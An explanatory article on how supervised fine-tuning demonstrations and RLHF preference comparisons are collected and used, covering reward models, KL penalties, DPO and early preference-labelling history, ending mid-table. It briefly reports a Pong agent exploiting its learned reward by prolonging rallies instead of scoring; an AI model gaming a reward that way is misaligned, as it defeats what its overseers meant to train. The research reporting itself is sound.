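# Supervised fine-tuning data and RLHF preference data: what annotators produce and how it was collected at scale

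## What are demonstrations and preference comparisons?

Demonstrations and preference comparisons are two kinds of human-made data that developers use to turn a language model from a text predictor into an assistant. For a demonstration, a person writes the answer that the model should give. For a comparison, a person reads two answers to the same request, usually both from models, and picks the better one. "Annotator" covers everyone who does this work, paid or volunteer, including people called labelers, contractors or crowdworkers.

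The starting point is a pretrained model, which has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text, much of it from the internet. By predicting one token after another, it can continue any text it is given. That text is called the prompt, and the text the model adds is called the response.

A likely continuation often isn't a helpful reply. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that if GPT-3, the company's 2020 model, were asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, it might go on about gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. Fortune (2022) reported that GPT-3 responded to the same request by writing more phrases of the same kind instead of answering. Either response is a fair guess at what would follow such a line on a web page. GPT-3 mostly had the knowledge it needed. OpenAI's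 *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described the company's extra training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users struggled to reach through prompts alone. That training took less than 2% of the compute and data used for pretraining.

The distinction between predictor and assistant has become less clear since GPT-3. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) found that mainstream models increasingly get some instruction data during mid-training, a late phase of pretraining on a smaller and more selective body of text. *OctoThinker* (2025) also described the practice as increasingly common. A recent "pretrained" model may therefore follow many instructions before anyone fine-tunes it. The survey treats this as preparation for the later stages, which developers still run.

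### The order of the stages

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI's InstructGPT models were trained in three steps, following the order used in earlier work on summaries.

1. Annotators write demonstrations, and the developer trains the pretrained model to reproduce them. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT).
2. The fine-tuned model writes several responses to each prompt, and annotators choose between them. The developer uses the choices to train a reward model, a separate model that gives any response a single score, so that the scores predict which response annotators would pick.
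3. The assistant-to-be writes fresh responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) means training a model against a reward that comes from people's preferences. The last two steps can repeat, with new comparisons between responses from the improved model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, still present this sequence as typical, though they also cover shortcuts. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains the assistant directly on the comparisons. Terms also vary. *Position* (2025), a paper on how researchers evaluate base models (models with pretraining only), uses "instruction-tuning" and "preference-tuning" for the two kinds of training after pretraining.

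### One prompt as two records

With invented text, the Moon request looks like this as a demonstration:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. |
| Response | In 1969, three astronauts flew to the Moon in a very big rocket. Two of them climbed down a ladder and walked around in the grey dust. They picked up some rocks, and then all three flew home. |

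And like this as a comparison:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. |
| Response 1 | In 1969, astronauts rode a rocket all the way to the Moon! They could jump really high, because the Moon has no gravity. |
| Response 2 | The Moon landing depended on an understanding of gravity, which Isaac Newton described in 1687 and Albert Einstein revised in 1915. |
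| Choice | Response 1 |
| Strength | Better (the options are slightly better, better and much better) |
| Reason | Response 1 is better than Response 2 because it describes the landing in words a child knows. |

An annotator wrote every word of the response in the demonstration, which meant deciding what a six-year-old can follow, choosing three or four facts, and getting them right. The prompt may come from someone else. At OpenAI, some prompts came from customers and some from annotators. Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to infer what the customer wanted and to skip requests they couldn't make sense of.

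In the comparison, models wrote both responses, and the annotator contributed a judgment and one sentence of explanation. The format follows *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which published the guidelines behind a public set of comparisons from NVIDIA. Annotators rated each response separately before choosing, and they could check facts with a search engine but could not use a language model. The guidelines also cover a case similar to the Moon case. When the better response is misleading but the worse one doesn't follow the instructions at all, annotators should choose "better", the middle of the three strengths.

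Much of this detail disappears before training. In the *TRL documentation* for Hugging Face's widely used library for this kind of training, a comparison consists of a prompt, a "chosen" text and a "rejected" text. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that even projects with fine-grained preference scales have reduced the answers to a win or loss when training the reward model.

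### What is missing from each record

A demonstration contains no bad answer for comparison. Someone who saw only the first table would know that the text about the ladder and the dust is acceptable, but not which of its features matter. They couldn't tell whether a version without the year, or one twice as long, would be worse. The annotator may have mentioned rocks because children like them, or for no reason. Thousands of other responses would have done equally well, and the record has no information about any of them. Liu and colleagues make the related point that qualities such as tone, politeness and creativity are hard to define through a single "correct" response.

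A comparison identifies a worse answer, but it doesn't establish that the preferred one is correct. Response 1 was preferred even though it is wrong about the Moon, which has about a sixth of the Earth's gravity. The annotator may have missed the error, or may have noticed it and still preferred a flawed story to a lecture on Newton; the choice would be the same either way. Lambert writes that the chosen answer is better relative to the alternatives shown, and that all the responses may be correct or all may be incorrect.

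Liu and colleagues give a real comparison in which someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma, and the other answered Cyril Ramaphosa, with a warning that its information might be out of date. The annotator preferred the second answer, which was correct. This record has the same structure as the Moon example, where the preferred answer was faulty, so only a reader who already knows the facts can tell which annotator chose correctly.

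Some projects set a minimum quality for the preferred response. Wang and colleagues gave annotators the option "neither response is valid" for cases where both responses were so bad that picking one was pointless, and they removed every comparison in which even one annotator chose it. This minimum was low, since the option was only for egregious failures. A narrow preference can also mean very little, because they instructed annotators who saw a tie to choose the shorter response as "slightly better".

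Both kinds of record reflect an annotator's interpretation of the prompt rather than what the user wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators did not write the customers' prompts and might have read them differently.

### Ratings, rankings, edits and clicks

Several other kinds of feedback look similar, and developers often convert one into another. The conversions tend to work in one direction only.

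An absolute rating is a score for one response against a fixed standard. On the NVIDIA scale, where 5 is perfectly helpful and 1 is useless, the two Moon responses might get a 3 and a 2. Those ratings determine the comparison, and some datasets are built this way. According to Lambert, the comparisons in UltraFeedback, a public collection of scored responses, pair the top-rated response to each prompt with a lower-rated one. The ratings can't be recovered from the comparison, because "better" is the right label for a 3 against a 2 and also for a 5 against a 4. The comparison alone therefore doesn't show whether the annotator saw two good responses or two poor ones.

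It is less clear how much this loss matters for training. *AIR* (2025) sorted pairs by the winner's score while keeping the spread of gaps between winner and loser the same. Training on pairs with high-scoring winners beat training on pairs with low-scoring ones by 9.35 points overall on its benchmarks. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) found that a pair's overall quality mattered far less than the gap between its two responses. One of its two models even did slightly better with poor pairs than with good ones. But its test used pairs whose two responses had identical scores, and a model can't learn much from such pairs, whatever their quality. *AIR*'s set-up is closer to how developers use comparisons, so its result probably deserves more weight.

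A ranking puts three or more responses to one prompt in order. Ranking four responses produces six pairwise comparisons at once. Like a single comparison, a ranking doesn't show whether even the top response is good. OpenAI's annotators scored each response from 1 to 7 and then ranked the whole set, with ties allowed. The researchers dropped the ties and trained the reward model on the rankings.

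An annotator can also edit a model's response instead of judging it. For example, the annotator might replace "no gravity" with "very weak gravity" in Response 1. The corrected text alone is a demonstration, and the corrected text paired with the original is a comparison with a known winner. The edit also marks exactly where the fault was, which a choice between Response 1 and Response 2 does not. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) suggests light human edits of weak responses as a source of training pairs but does not test the idea.

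A thumbs-up click concerns one response, like a rating, with only two possible values. The person clicking is usually the user who wrote the prompt and so knows what it meant. Two thumbs-up clicks on different responses give no order between them. Software can go the other way and split a comparison into two click-like records. Hugging Face's *Data Utilities* has an example in which the prompt is "The sky is", and the split marks "blue" as true and "green" as false. That is harmless for the sky. The same operation on the Moon comparison would mark the claim about no gravity as true and the accurate sentence about Newton and Einstein as false, and the annotator endorsed neither verdict. (When an assistant shows a user two responses and asks which is better, the answer is a full comparison. What counts is the question, whoever is clicking.)

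### When a winning response becomes a demonstration

A developer can turn a preference comparison into a demonstration by keeping the prompt and Response 1, discarding Response 2 and the choice, and adding the result to the fine-tuning data. It is a demonstration because the model is trained to imitate the response, even though no person wrote it. For example, *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), on a family of Portuguese language models, lists "Preference Data (Chosen)" among its fine-tuning data, alongside translation and coding.

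The annotator judged only that the preferred response was better than the other one. Fine-tuning on that response treats it as text the model should imitate, which is a stronger claim that nobody has checked. For example, a model fine-tuned on Response 1 learns to tell children, incorrectly, that the Moon has no gravity.

Geng and colleagues found that the same responses can harm a model when used as demonstrations and help it slightly when used in preference comparisons. They started from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 judged the responses instead of a person, and kept only responses from models weaker than the two Llama 3 models they planned to train. Each remaining winner was therefore a weak response that GPT-4 had preferred to a weaker one. Training the models to imitate the winners lowered the smaller model's average over eight benchmarks from 57.8 to 54.0 and the larger model's from 63.9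 to 56.1. Training them with DPO on the same winners paired with their losers raised the original averages slightly, to 59.0 and 64.5.

A comparison gives the model a direction to move in but, unlike a demonstration, no indication of where to stop. A toy experiment in the same paper illustrates this. The smaller model initially wrote about six bold section headings per response. After imitating responses with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After learning to prefer three headings over two, it wrote 81, turning nearly every word into a heading. With the preference reversed, it wrote about one.

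A winning response makes a useful demonstration if it is better than what the model would write anyway. In further tests by Geng and colleagues, imitation helped only when the responses came from a model stronger than the one being trained. A comparison doesn't show whether the winner is better than the model's usual output. Sampling more candidates and keeping the best makes a better winner more likely, but *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) points out that a model may rarely produce a strong response to a badly written prompt, in which case the best candidate is weak too. To reuse winners safely, a developer needs each one judged on its own, for example through a rating or a second reading by an annotator.

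## How does a model learn from each kind of data?

A demonstration gives the model a target for every token of a response, and training makes those tokens more probable. A comparison records only which of two responses the annotator preferred, so training must convert that preference into scores or into a change in how probable each response is. In both cases, the developer defines a loss, a number that is large when the model's predictions fit the data badly, and adjusts the model's weights in small steps to reduce it.

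### Demonstrations: one prediction per token

At every position in a text, a language model gives a probability to each token that could come next. During SFT, the training software runs the model over the prompt and the annotator's response together and looks up the probability of each token that the annotator actually wrote. The loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

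$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ to $y_T$ are the tokens of the response, and the logarithm is natural. Suppose the response is "They flew home", each word is one token, and the model gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.61 and 0.22, which add up to about 2.53. This is also the negative logarithm of 0.08, the probability of the whole response. Developers usually divide the total by the number of response tokens, which gives 0.84 here. The word "flew" accounts for almost two thirds of the loss, so most of the correction goes to that token.

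The model may have given "flew" a low probability only because "went" and "travelled" would have worked just as well. The loss still penalizes probability on "went" exactly as much as probability on "swam".

Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, class supervised fine-tuning as behaviour cloning, an older family of methods that researchers used in the 1980s to make a vehicle copy a human driver. Its usual weakness is that small errors compound. The model is trained to predict each token from text an annotator wrote, but in use it predicts from its own earlier output, so one odd choice can lead it into text unlike any demonstration.

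Loss on demonstrations is an imperfect measure of response quality. Ouyang and colleagues found that loss on demonstrations held out from training stopped improving after one pass through the data. They trained for 16 passes because the responses kept improving, as judged by the reward model's scores and annotators' preferences.

### Why the prompt's tokens don't count

The sum above covers only the response. The model still reads the prompt, but its predictions of the prompt's tokens don't count towards the loss, a practice called masking. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reason: an assistant should learn to answer users, not to predict what they will ask, and a loss on prompts can make the model memorise them. Masking also keeps long prompts from dominating the loss. With a 500-token prompt and a three-token response, less than 1% of the terms in an unmasked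 loss would come from the response. *Jais and Jais-chat* (2023), on a family of Arabic-centred models, reports using masking so that training would not penalise short responses.

Masking has less experimental support than its popularity suggests. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, gave prompt tokens a partial weight instead of masking them. For data with short responses, weights between 0.01 and 0.5 improved results on multiple-choice and short-answer benchmarks, while a weight near 1 worked better on benchmarks that required long answers.

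*On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test of 35 combinations of prompt and response weights, using five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets. The standard setting (no weight on the prompt, full weight on the response) did not have the best average score for any of the 15 pairings of model and dataset. The best setting for each pairing beat it by 6.55% on average, with gains of more than 10% in six pairings and less than 5% in the other nine. These gains are probably inflated, because Chatterjee and colleagues picked the best of 35 settings on the same benchmarks they used to report the improvement. Treating the prompt exactly like the response, as pretraining does, was best in only one pairing. Masking the prompt therefore looks like a reasonable default that a developer with time to experiment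 can often improve on a little.

Masking is also a weak privacy measure. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), an attacker plants examples in the fine-tuning data and later tries to recover other people's prompts from the model. Masking reduced near-verbatim recovery but did not stop it. The model has to use the prompt to predict the response, so its weights still adapt to the prompt's content.

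### Comparisons: from choices to scores

A comparison has no target tokens, so the developer needs a rule for turning an annotator's choice into something a model can learn. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons.

It starts from the assumption that each option has a positive strength, and that the odds of choosing A over B are the ratio of their strengths, $a/b$. If A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, people pick A three times out of four, so the probability is $a/(a+b)$. A neural network can output any number, including negative ones, so it is convenient to write each strength as the exponential of a score, $a = e^{s_A}$ and $b = e^{s_B}$. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{s_A}$ then gives:

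$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A} + e^{s_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}} = \sigma(s_A - s_B)$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any difference in scores into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73%, and 3 gives 95%.

To build a reward model, developers typically take a language model, remove the final layer that produces token probabilities, and put in a layer that produces one number. That number is the score $r(x, y)$ of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's actual choice, where $y_w$ is the winner and $y_l$ the loser:

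$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

If only the final layer is trained, this is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features, as Liu and colleagues explain. In practice, developers train the whole network.

Suppose the reward model scores Response 1 at 1.2 and Response 2 at 0.2. The difference is 1, so the model predicts a 73% chance that the annotator prefers Response 1. The loss is 0.31 if the annotator does and 1.31 if the annotator prefers Response 2. The correction to the score difference is proportional to the probability the model gave to the response the annotator didn't choose, which is 0.27 if the annotator picks Response 1 and 0.73 if the annotator picks Response 2. Choosing Response 2 therefore moves the difference 2.7 times as much as choosing Response 1, in the opposite direction. If 73 of 100 annotators pick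 Response 1, the corrections cancel and the difference stays at 1. A small difference can mean that the responses are about equally good, or that annotators disagree about which is better.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same 73%, and there is no way to tell from the data which pair is right. The added constant can even vary from prompt to prompt, because annotators compare only responses to the same prompt. If an explanation of the Moon landing scores 2 and some tax advice scores 1, it therefore doesn't follow that the explanation is better. Ouyang and colleagues fixed the zero point by shifting all scores until their annotators' demonstrations averaged 0. Still, a single network produces all the scores, so they can be roughly comparable across prompts. Meta checked the reward models for Llama 2, its 2023 family of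 models, against annotators' ratings on a seven-point scale and found that higher scores generally went with higher ratings.

### Rankings and strengths of preference

A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons, which is 6 for four responses and 36 for nine. Annotators for InstructGPT ranked between four and nine responses at a time, which made comparisons much faster to collect.

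However, the 36 comparisons are far from independent. If a ranking puts A above B and B above C, it also puts A above C, and each of the nine responses appears in eight comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, so each response could contribute to eight separate updates of the weights. The reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data, fitting the training responses at the expense of accuracy on new ones.

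They solved this by keeping all the comparisons from one prompt in a single batch element, the unit that the software processes together before an update. The reward model scores each of the nine responses once. The software computes the losses for all 36 pairs from those scores and uses their average in one update. This reduced computation and made the reward model considerably more accurate on held-out data. Averaging also prevents a prompt with nine responses from counting six times as much as a prompt with four.

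Strength of preference is harder to use. The basic loss is the same whether the annotator found the winner barely better or far better. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin $m$ that depended on the annotator's answer:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l) - m\big)$$

In the milder of two versions, $m$ was 1 for "significantly better", 2/3 for "better", 1/3 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better" or "unsure". With the earlier scores of 1.2 and 0.2, if the annotator marked the winner as significantly better, the margin equals the difference between the scores. The loss is then 0.69 instead of 0.31, so training keeps pushing the scores apart.

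The benefit was small. On Meta's helpfulness test, the reward model's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 63.0%. Tripling the margins raised accuracy on the "significantly better" pairs from 79.1% to 80.7% but lowered it slightly on the closest pairs, from 54.5% to 54.3%. The larger margins also pushed scores toward the extremes, which Meta noted could cause trouble in reinforcement learning. Such small gains may help explain why many projects collect graded preferences but train only on which response won.

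### Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift

Once the reward model exists, training can continue without annotators. A reinforcement learning algorithm makes responses with better-than-expected scores more likely and the others less likely. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far a single update can change the model.

Maximising the score alone would be a mistake, because the reward model is only an approximation. It has learned from comparisons between fairly ordinary responses. If thorough responses usually won, it may give its highest scores to text that repeats itself at great length, simply because no annotator ever saw such text and rejected it. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the SFT model, and train for the highest average value of:

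$$r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training writes response $y$, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the SFT model does, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the model is penalized for drifting from the SFT model. If the two models are equally likely to write the response, the penalty is zero. The logarithm's average over the trained model's own responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, so researchers often call this a "KL penalty".

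The penalty adds up over the tokens in a response. Suppose a response has 200 tokens and the new model assigns each one 1.2 times the probability that the SFT model did. The natural logarithm of 1.2 is 0.18, so the total for the response is about 36. With $\beta$ at 0.01, the value Meta used for the two smaller sizes of Llama 2, the penalty is about 0.36. The change improves the training objective only if it raises the reward model's score by more than that.

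The penalty also keeps responses varied, since a model trained only to maximize the score would settle on the single highest-scoring response to each prompt. But it does not preserve all of the model's earlier abilities. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT got worse at some public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation from French. They reduced these declines by adding a second term to the objective, which rewarded the model for predicting pretraining text.

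### DPO: comparisons without a reward model

This pipeline must keep several models in memory and constantly generate new text. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can optimise the same penalised objective with a single loss on the comparisons.

For any reward $r$, mathematicians can write down the model that does best on the penalised objective. It takes each response's probability under the starting model, now written $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for "reference", and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward:

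$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

Dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. For example, a prompt might have only two possible responses, each with probability 0.5 under the reference model and with rewards of 1.2 and 0.2. If $\beta$ is 1, the best model writes them 73% and 27% of the time. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the penalty for departing from the reference model is weaker, and the split is 88% to 12%. The formula has little direct use for real text, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response the model could write.

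The next step is to solve the formula for the reward:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Finally, this expression replaces the reward in the Bradley-Terry model. Only the difference between two rewards matters there, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses because they share a prompt. The intractable sum cancels. If $\rho(y)$ stands for the ratio $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, the factor by which training has changed a response's probability, the loss contains only the two language models:

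$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)]\big)$$

At the start of training, the model and the reference are identical, so the model's implied probability that the winner is preferred is 50% and the loss is 0.69 for every comparison. Suppose training doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the implied probability rises to 67% and the loss falls to 0.41. Each update gives more weight to comparisons that the model still orders wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

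The loss depends only on the gap between the two ratios, so it can fall while both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected response's probability drops faster. The same lack of a stopping point made a model write 81 headings in Geng and colleagues' experiment.

In the original tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO. When summarizing Reddit posts, DPO beat human-written summaries in about 61% of GPT-4's comparisons, against 57% for PPO at its best setting, and people comparing the two methods preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. Fine-tuning on the winning summaries alone, as if they were demonstrations, did not significantly improve on the SFT model. The evidence on dialogue was weaker, because Rafailov and colleagues could not get the available PPO model to beat Pythia-2.8B, a small model that had only been pretrained. In place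 of PPO, they generated 128 responses and kept the one that a reward model scored highest, and DPO matched or beat this method.

These results are from 2023 and from models that are tiny by current standards, but the method has lasted. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits DPO with making training simpler and more stable. Basic DPO loses PPO's exploration, however, because the model trains only on responses already in the dataset. PPO can use the reward model to judge new responses, including responses to prompts that no annotator has seen.

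### How much information is in each record?

A comparison has two possible outcomes, so it provides at most one bit of information, and it provides a full bit only if both outcomes were equally likely. If the reward model already gives one response a 73% chance of being chosen, the annotator's choice provides 0.84 bits on average. At 99%, it provides almost none. A ranking provides more information, but less than its number of pairs suggests. Nine responses form 36 pairs and can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so a full ranking provides at most about 18.5 bits, around half of what 36 independent comparisons could provide.

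A demonstration has a target at every token. In the three-token example, the loss of 2.53 corresponds to 3.6 bits, and at the same rate a 200-token response would contain about 240 bits. Many of those bits concern incidental wording, such as "flew" instead of "went". The single bit in a comparison is about quality, but it applies to two whole responses. The model can learn which of several hundred tokens led to the preference only by training on many other comparisons.

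*Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (2024) compares demonstrations with preference labels in a small test. One of its authors wrote four demonstrations of a personal writing style and also labelled 500 comparisons between responses from Mistral 7B, a small open model. Training on the four demonstrations with a method called DITTO worked better than DPO on all 500 comparisons. Even when the researchers first fine-tuned the model on the demonstrations, so that the responses being compared were closer to the desired style, DPO needed more than 500 comparisons to match that result. The test involved only one person, and DITTO differs from plain SFT because it also generates comparisons by treating each demonstration as better than the model's own attempts. Style also favours demonstrations, because the wording is what the model has to learn. The result shows that a few examples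 can convey a lot when the model's own responses are all far from the target, but it is weak evidence about general assistants.

### Does one score per response fit people's choices?

Reward models and DPO both depend on the Bradley-Terry assumption that each option has a single score, and that the scores of any two options determine the odds of people choosing one over the other. Odds therefore multiply along a chain. If people choose A over B at odds of 2 to 1, and B over C at 3 to 1, they must choose A over C at 6 to 1. This rule follows from a broader principle, Luce's choice axiom (1959), under which the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available.

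Economists and psychologists have long expected the product rule to fail for near-copies. For example, two explanations of the Moon landing might be identical except that one wrongly claims the Moon has no gravity. If half of readers prefer a poem about the landing to the first explanation, and half prefer it to the second, the rule implies that the two explanations are evenly matched. But almost everyone who notices the error would pick the correct explanation, because the error is the only difference between the two, whereas choosing between an explanation and a poem is a matter of taste.

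Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested this on 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The votes covered 129 models between April 2023 and August 2024. Before looking at any votes, the researchers classified each pair of models as two versions of one model, two sizes from one generation, two other models from the same company, or unrelated. They then dropped ties and estimated how lopsided the votes were relative to the gap in the models' overall scores, with unrelated pairs as the baseline:

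| Pair of models | Decisiveness relative to unrelated pairs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 |
| Sizes from one generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 |
| Other models from one company | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 |

A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 70% to 76%. In one case, the larger Llama 3 model beat the smaller one in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. Among unrelated models, the product rule held almost exactly. A 2025 release of about 136,000 votes showed effects in the same direction, with smaller multipliers for versions and sizes and wider uncertainty. The size and company effects changed little with the treatment of ties, but the version effect fell to 1.21 when Bakshi and colleagues kept all ties.

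So it is wrong to assume that a single score per model determines the odds for every pairing. The error is in how often the better model is predicted to win, and correcting for it left the leaderboard's order almost unchanged.

The human votes can't test Luce's full axiom because Arena shows only two answers at a time, so Bakshi and colleagues had four AI judges choose from menus of three. Adding a near-copy of one of two answers, rather than an unrelated third option, raised the odds of the other answer over the original by about 10%, as the theory predicts. But when they compared choices within the same prompt, the shift was only about 3%, and the interval included zero. Part of the larger effect may be because related models do well and badly on the same prompts.

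That matters for reward models, which score a response to a given prompt rather than a model across all prompts. Two responses sampled from the same model are often nearly identical, so the Arena result suggests that training may misjudge the gaps between them and that a single $\beta$ in DPO may be wrong for some pairs. Bakshi and colleagues looked for this effect in 177,467 human comparisons of summaries, but called their test inconclusive. Choices between two samples from one model were 1.17 times as decisive as expected in the full data, but the ratio was only 1.02 in the part used for training and 1.08 in the rest, and neither ratio was clearly different from 1.

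## How were the first preference datasets for text collected?

The method came from research on robotics and video games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained agents to control simulated robots and to play Atari games without seeing the score. Contractors watched two clips of an agent, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. A reward model was fitted to their choices using the Bradley-Terry rule, and the agent then trained on the rewards it predicted. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did.

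These comparisons were quick and cheap to collect. Contractors needed three to five seconds for each one, and 700 were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning on the simulated robots. The Atari games took 5,500, with more mixed results. The researchers themselves taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in under an hour. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing in one Atari run.

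Christiano and colleagues also found that the timing of the comparisons mattered. If the reward model learned only from clips of the untrained agent, it had no information about behaviour that the agent discovered later. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept up the same volley indefinitely. Human error wasn't the cause, because this test used simulated annotators that always preferred the clip with the higher true score. The researchers concluded that people should keep giving feedback throughout training.

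### Choosing the best of four

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. In two of its tasks, the model continued a book excerpt, cheerfully in one and with vivid physical description in the other. In the other two, it summarized Reddit posts and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, respectively. Scale AI, a data-labeling company, supplied the annotators.

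An annotator saw one prompt with four responses and picked the best. Prompts took time to read, so showing four responses instead of two yielded more comparisons for each prompt read. For example, a Reddit post could be 500 tokens long and a summary 75. An annotator who reads the post and two summaries reads 650 tokens and produces one winner-loser pair. With four summaries, the annotator reads 800 tokens and produces three pairs, or about 267 tokens per pair, though the choice doesn't show how the three losers rank against each other.

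To learn from these choices, the reward model used an extension of the Bradley-Terry rule to four options:

$$P(\text{response } b \text{ is best}) = \frac{e^{r(x, y_b)}}{e^{r(x, y_1)} + e^{r(x, y_2)} + e^{r(x, y_3)} + e^{r(x, y_4)}}$$

If one response scores 1 and the other three score 0, the predicted chance that the annotator picks the first is 48%. With only one other response, also scoring 0, the chance would be 73%.

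The written instructions were only a few lines long. For the cheerful continuations, annotators had to choose the most positive and happy continuation and treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative. A good summary of a Reddit post was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, while a bad one included information that wasn't in the post. Because these instructions left a lot open to interpretation, the researchers also gave Scale about 100 examples they had labeled themselves.

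In an earlier version, annotators rated each response from 1 to 10, but Ziegler and colleagues found it hard to tell which annotators were doing the job well. Good annotators often used the scale differently from one another. When most ratings were 7s and 8s, a careless annotator could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy. Ratings also drifted during training as annotators got used to the changing responses.

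Scale checked its freelancers' work with test questions, which were ones where several members of a small group of trusted annotators had agreed on the best response. It mixed these in with the real work and removed freelancers who did badly. The published totals leave out the test questions and the discarded work, so the actual amount of labor was somewhat higher.

The style tasks needed about 5,000 choices each. Annotators preferred the resulting models to the original GPT-2 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. Using 20,000 choices instead of 5,000 gave no clear improvement. For summaries, the main models used 60,000 choices, but 5% of questions went to five annotators each, which implies about 50,000 different questions.

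### Labeling while the model trains

Following the 2017 result, Ziegler and colleagues built a system in which annotators compared responses from the model while it was still learning, which researchers now call on-policy data. The first comparisons trained the initial reward model. As reinforcement learning continued, the system sent new responses to Scale for annotation. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that answers typically came back within about 30 minutes. The system kept at least 1,000 questions waiting for annotators and paused training if the answers fell behind. It retrained the reward model 19 more times, each time on all the data collected so far.

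For the style tasks, continuous labeling was no better than collecting all the choices in advance. For summaries, it seemed to help, but it is unclear how much. Ziegler and colleagues report in their introduction that annotators preferred the model with continuous labeling on 71% of Reddit posts, but their detailed results give 64%, along with 65% for news articles. Results also varied a lot between training runs. In the same set of evaluations, the model trained on 60,000 choices beat the one trained on 30,000 on only 40% of Reddit posts, though the extra data probably did not make the summaries worse. A 64% win rate from one pair of runs is therefore fairly weak evidence.

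Collecting labels during training had clear drawbacks. A bug in any part of the system stopped everything, and the 30-minute turnaround left little time to check the answers. By the time Scale identified a poor annotator, the reward model might already have learned from that person's choices. The test questions also became easier to spot, because they contained responses from the original GPT-2, while the real questions contained responses from the model being trained, which grew less like GPT-2's.

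The loop ran with little supervision, as one accident showed. A code change reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty for drift, so the model still wrote fluent text but was trained towards the responses annotators liked least. Because annotators followed their instructions and gave sexually explicit text low ratings, the model soon produced nothing else. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after the run had finished. Ziegler and colleagues suggested giving annotators a way to stop training, like the cord that workers can pull on a Toyota production line.

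### How the summarizer learned to copy

The summarization models had a larger problem, which came from the annotators' choices themselves. The model trained on 60,000 choices mostly copied whole sentences from the text it was supposed to summarize. OpenAI measured how many sentences in each system's summaries were new, and the researchers checked 30 summaries per dataset for accuracy:

| Source of summaries | New sentences, Reddit | New sentences, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
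|---|---|---|---|---|
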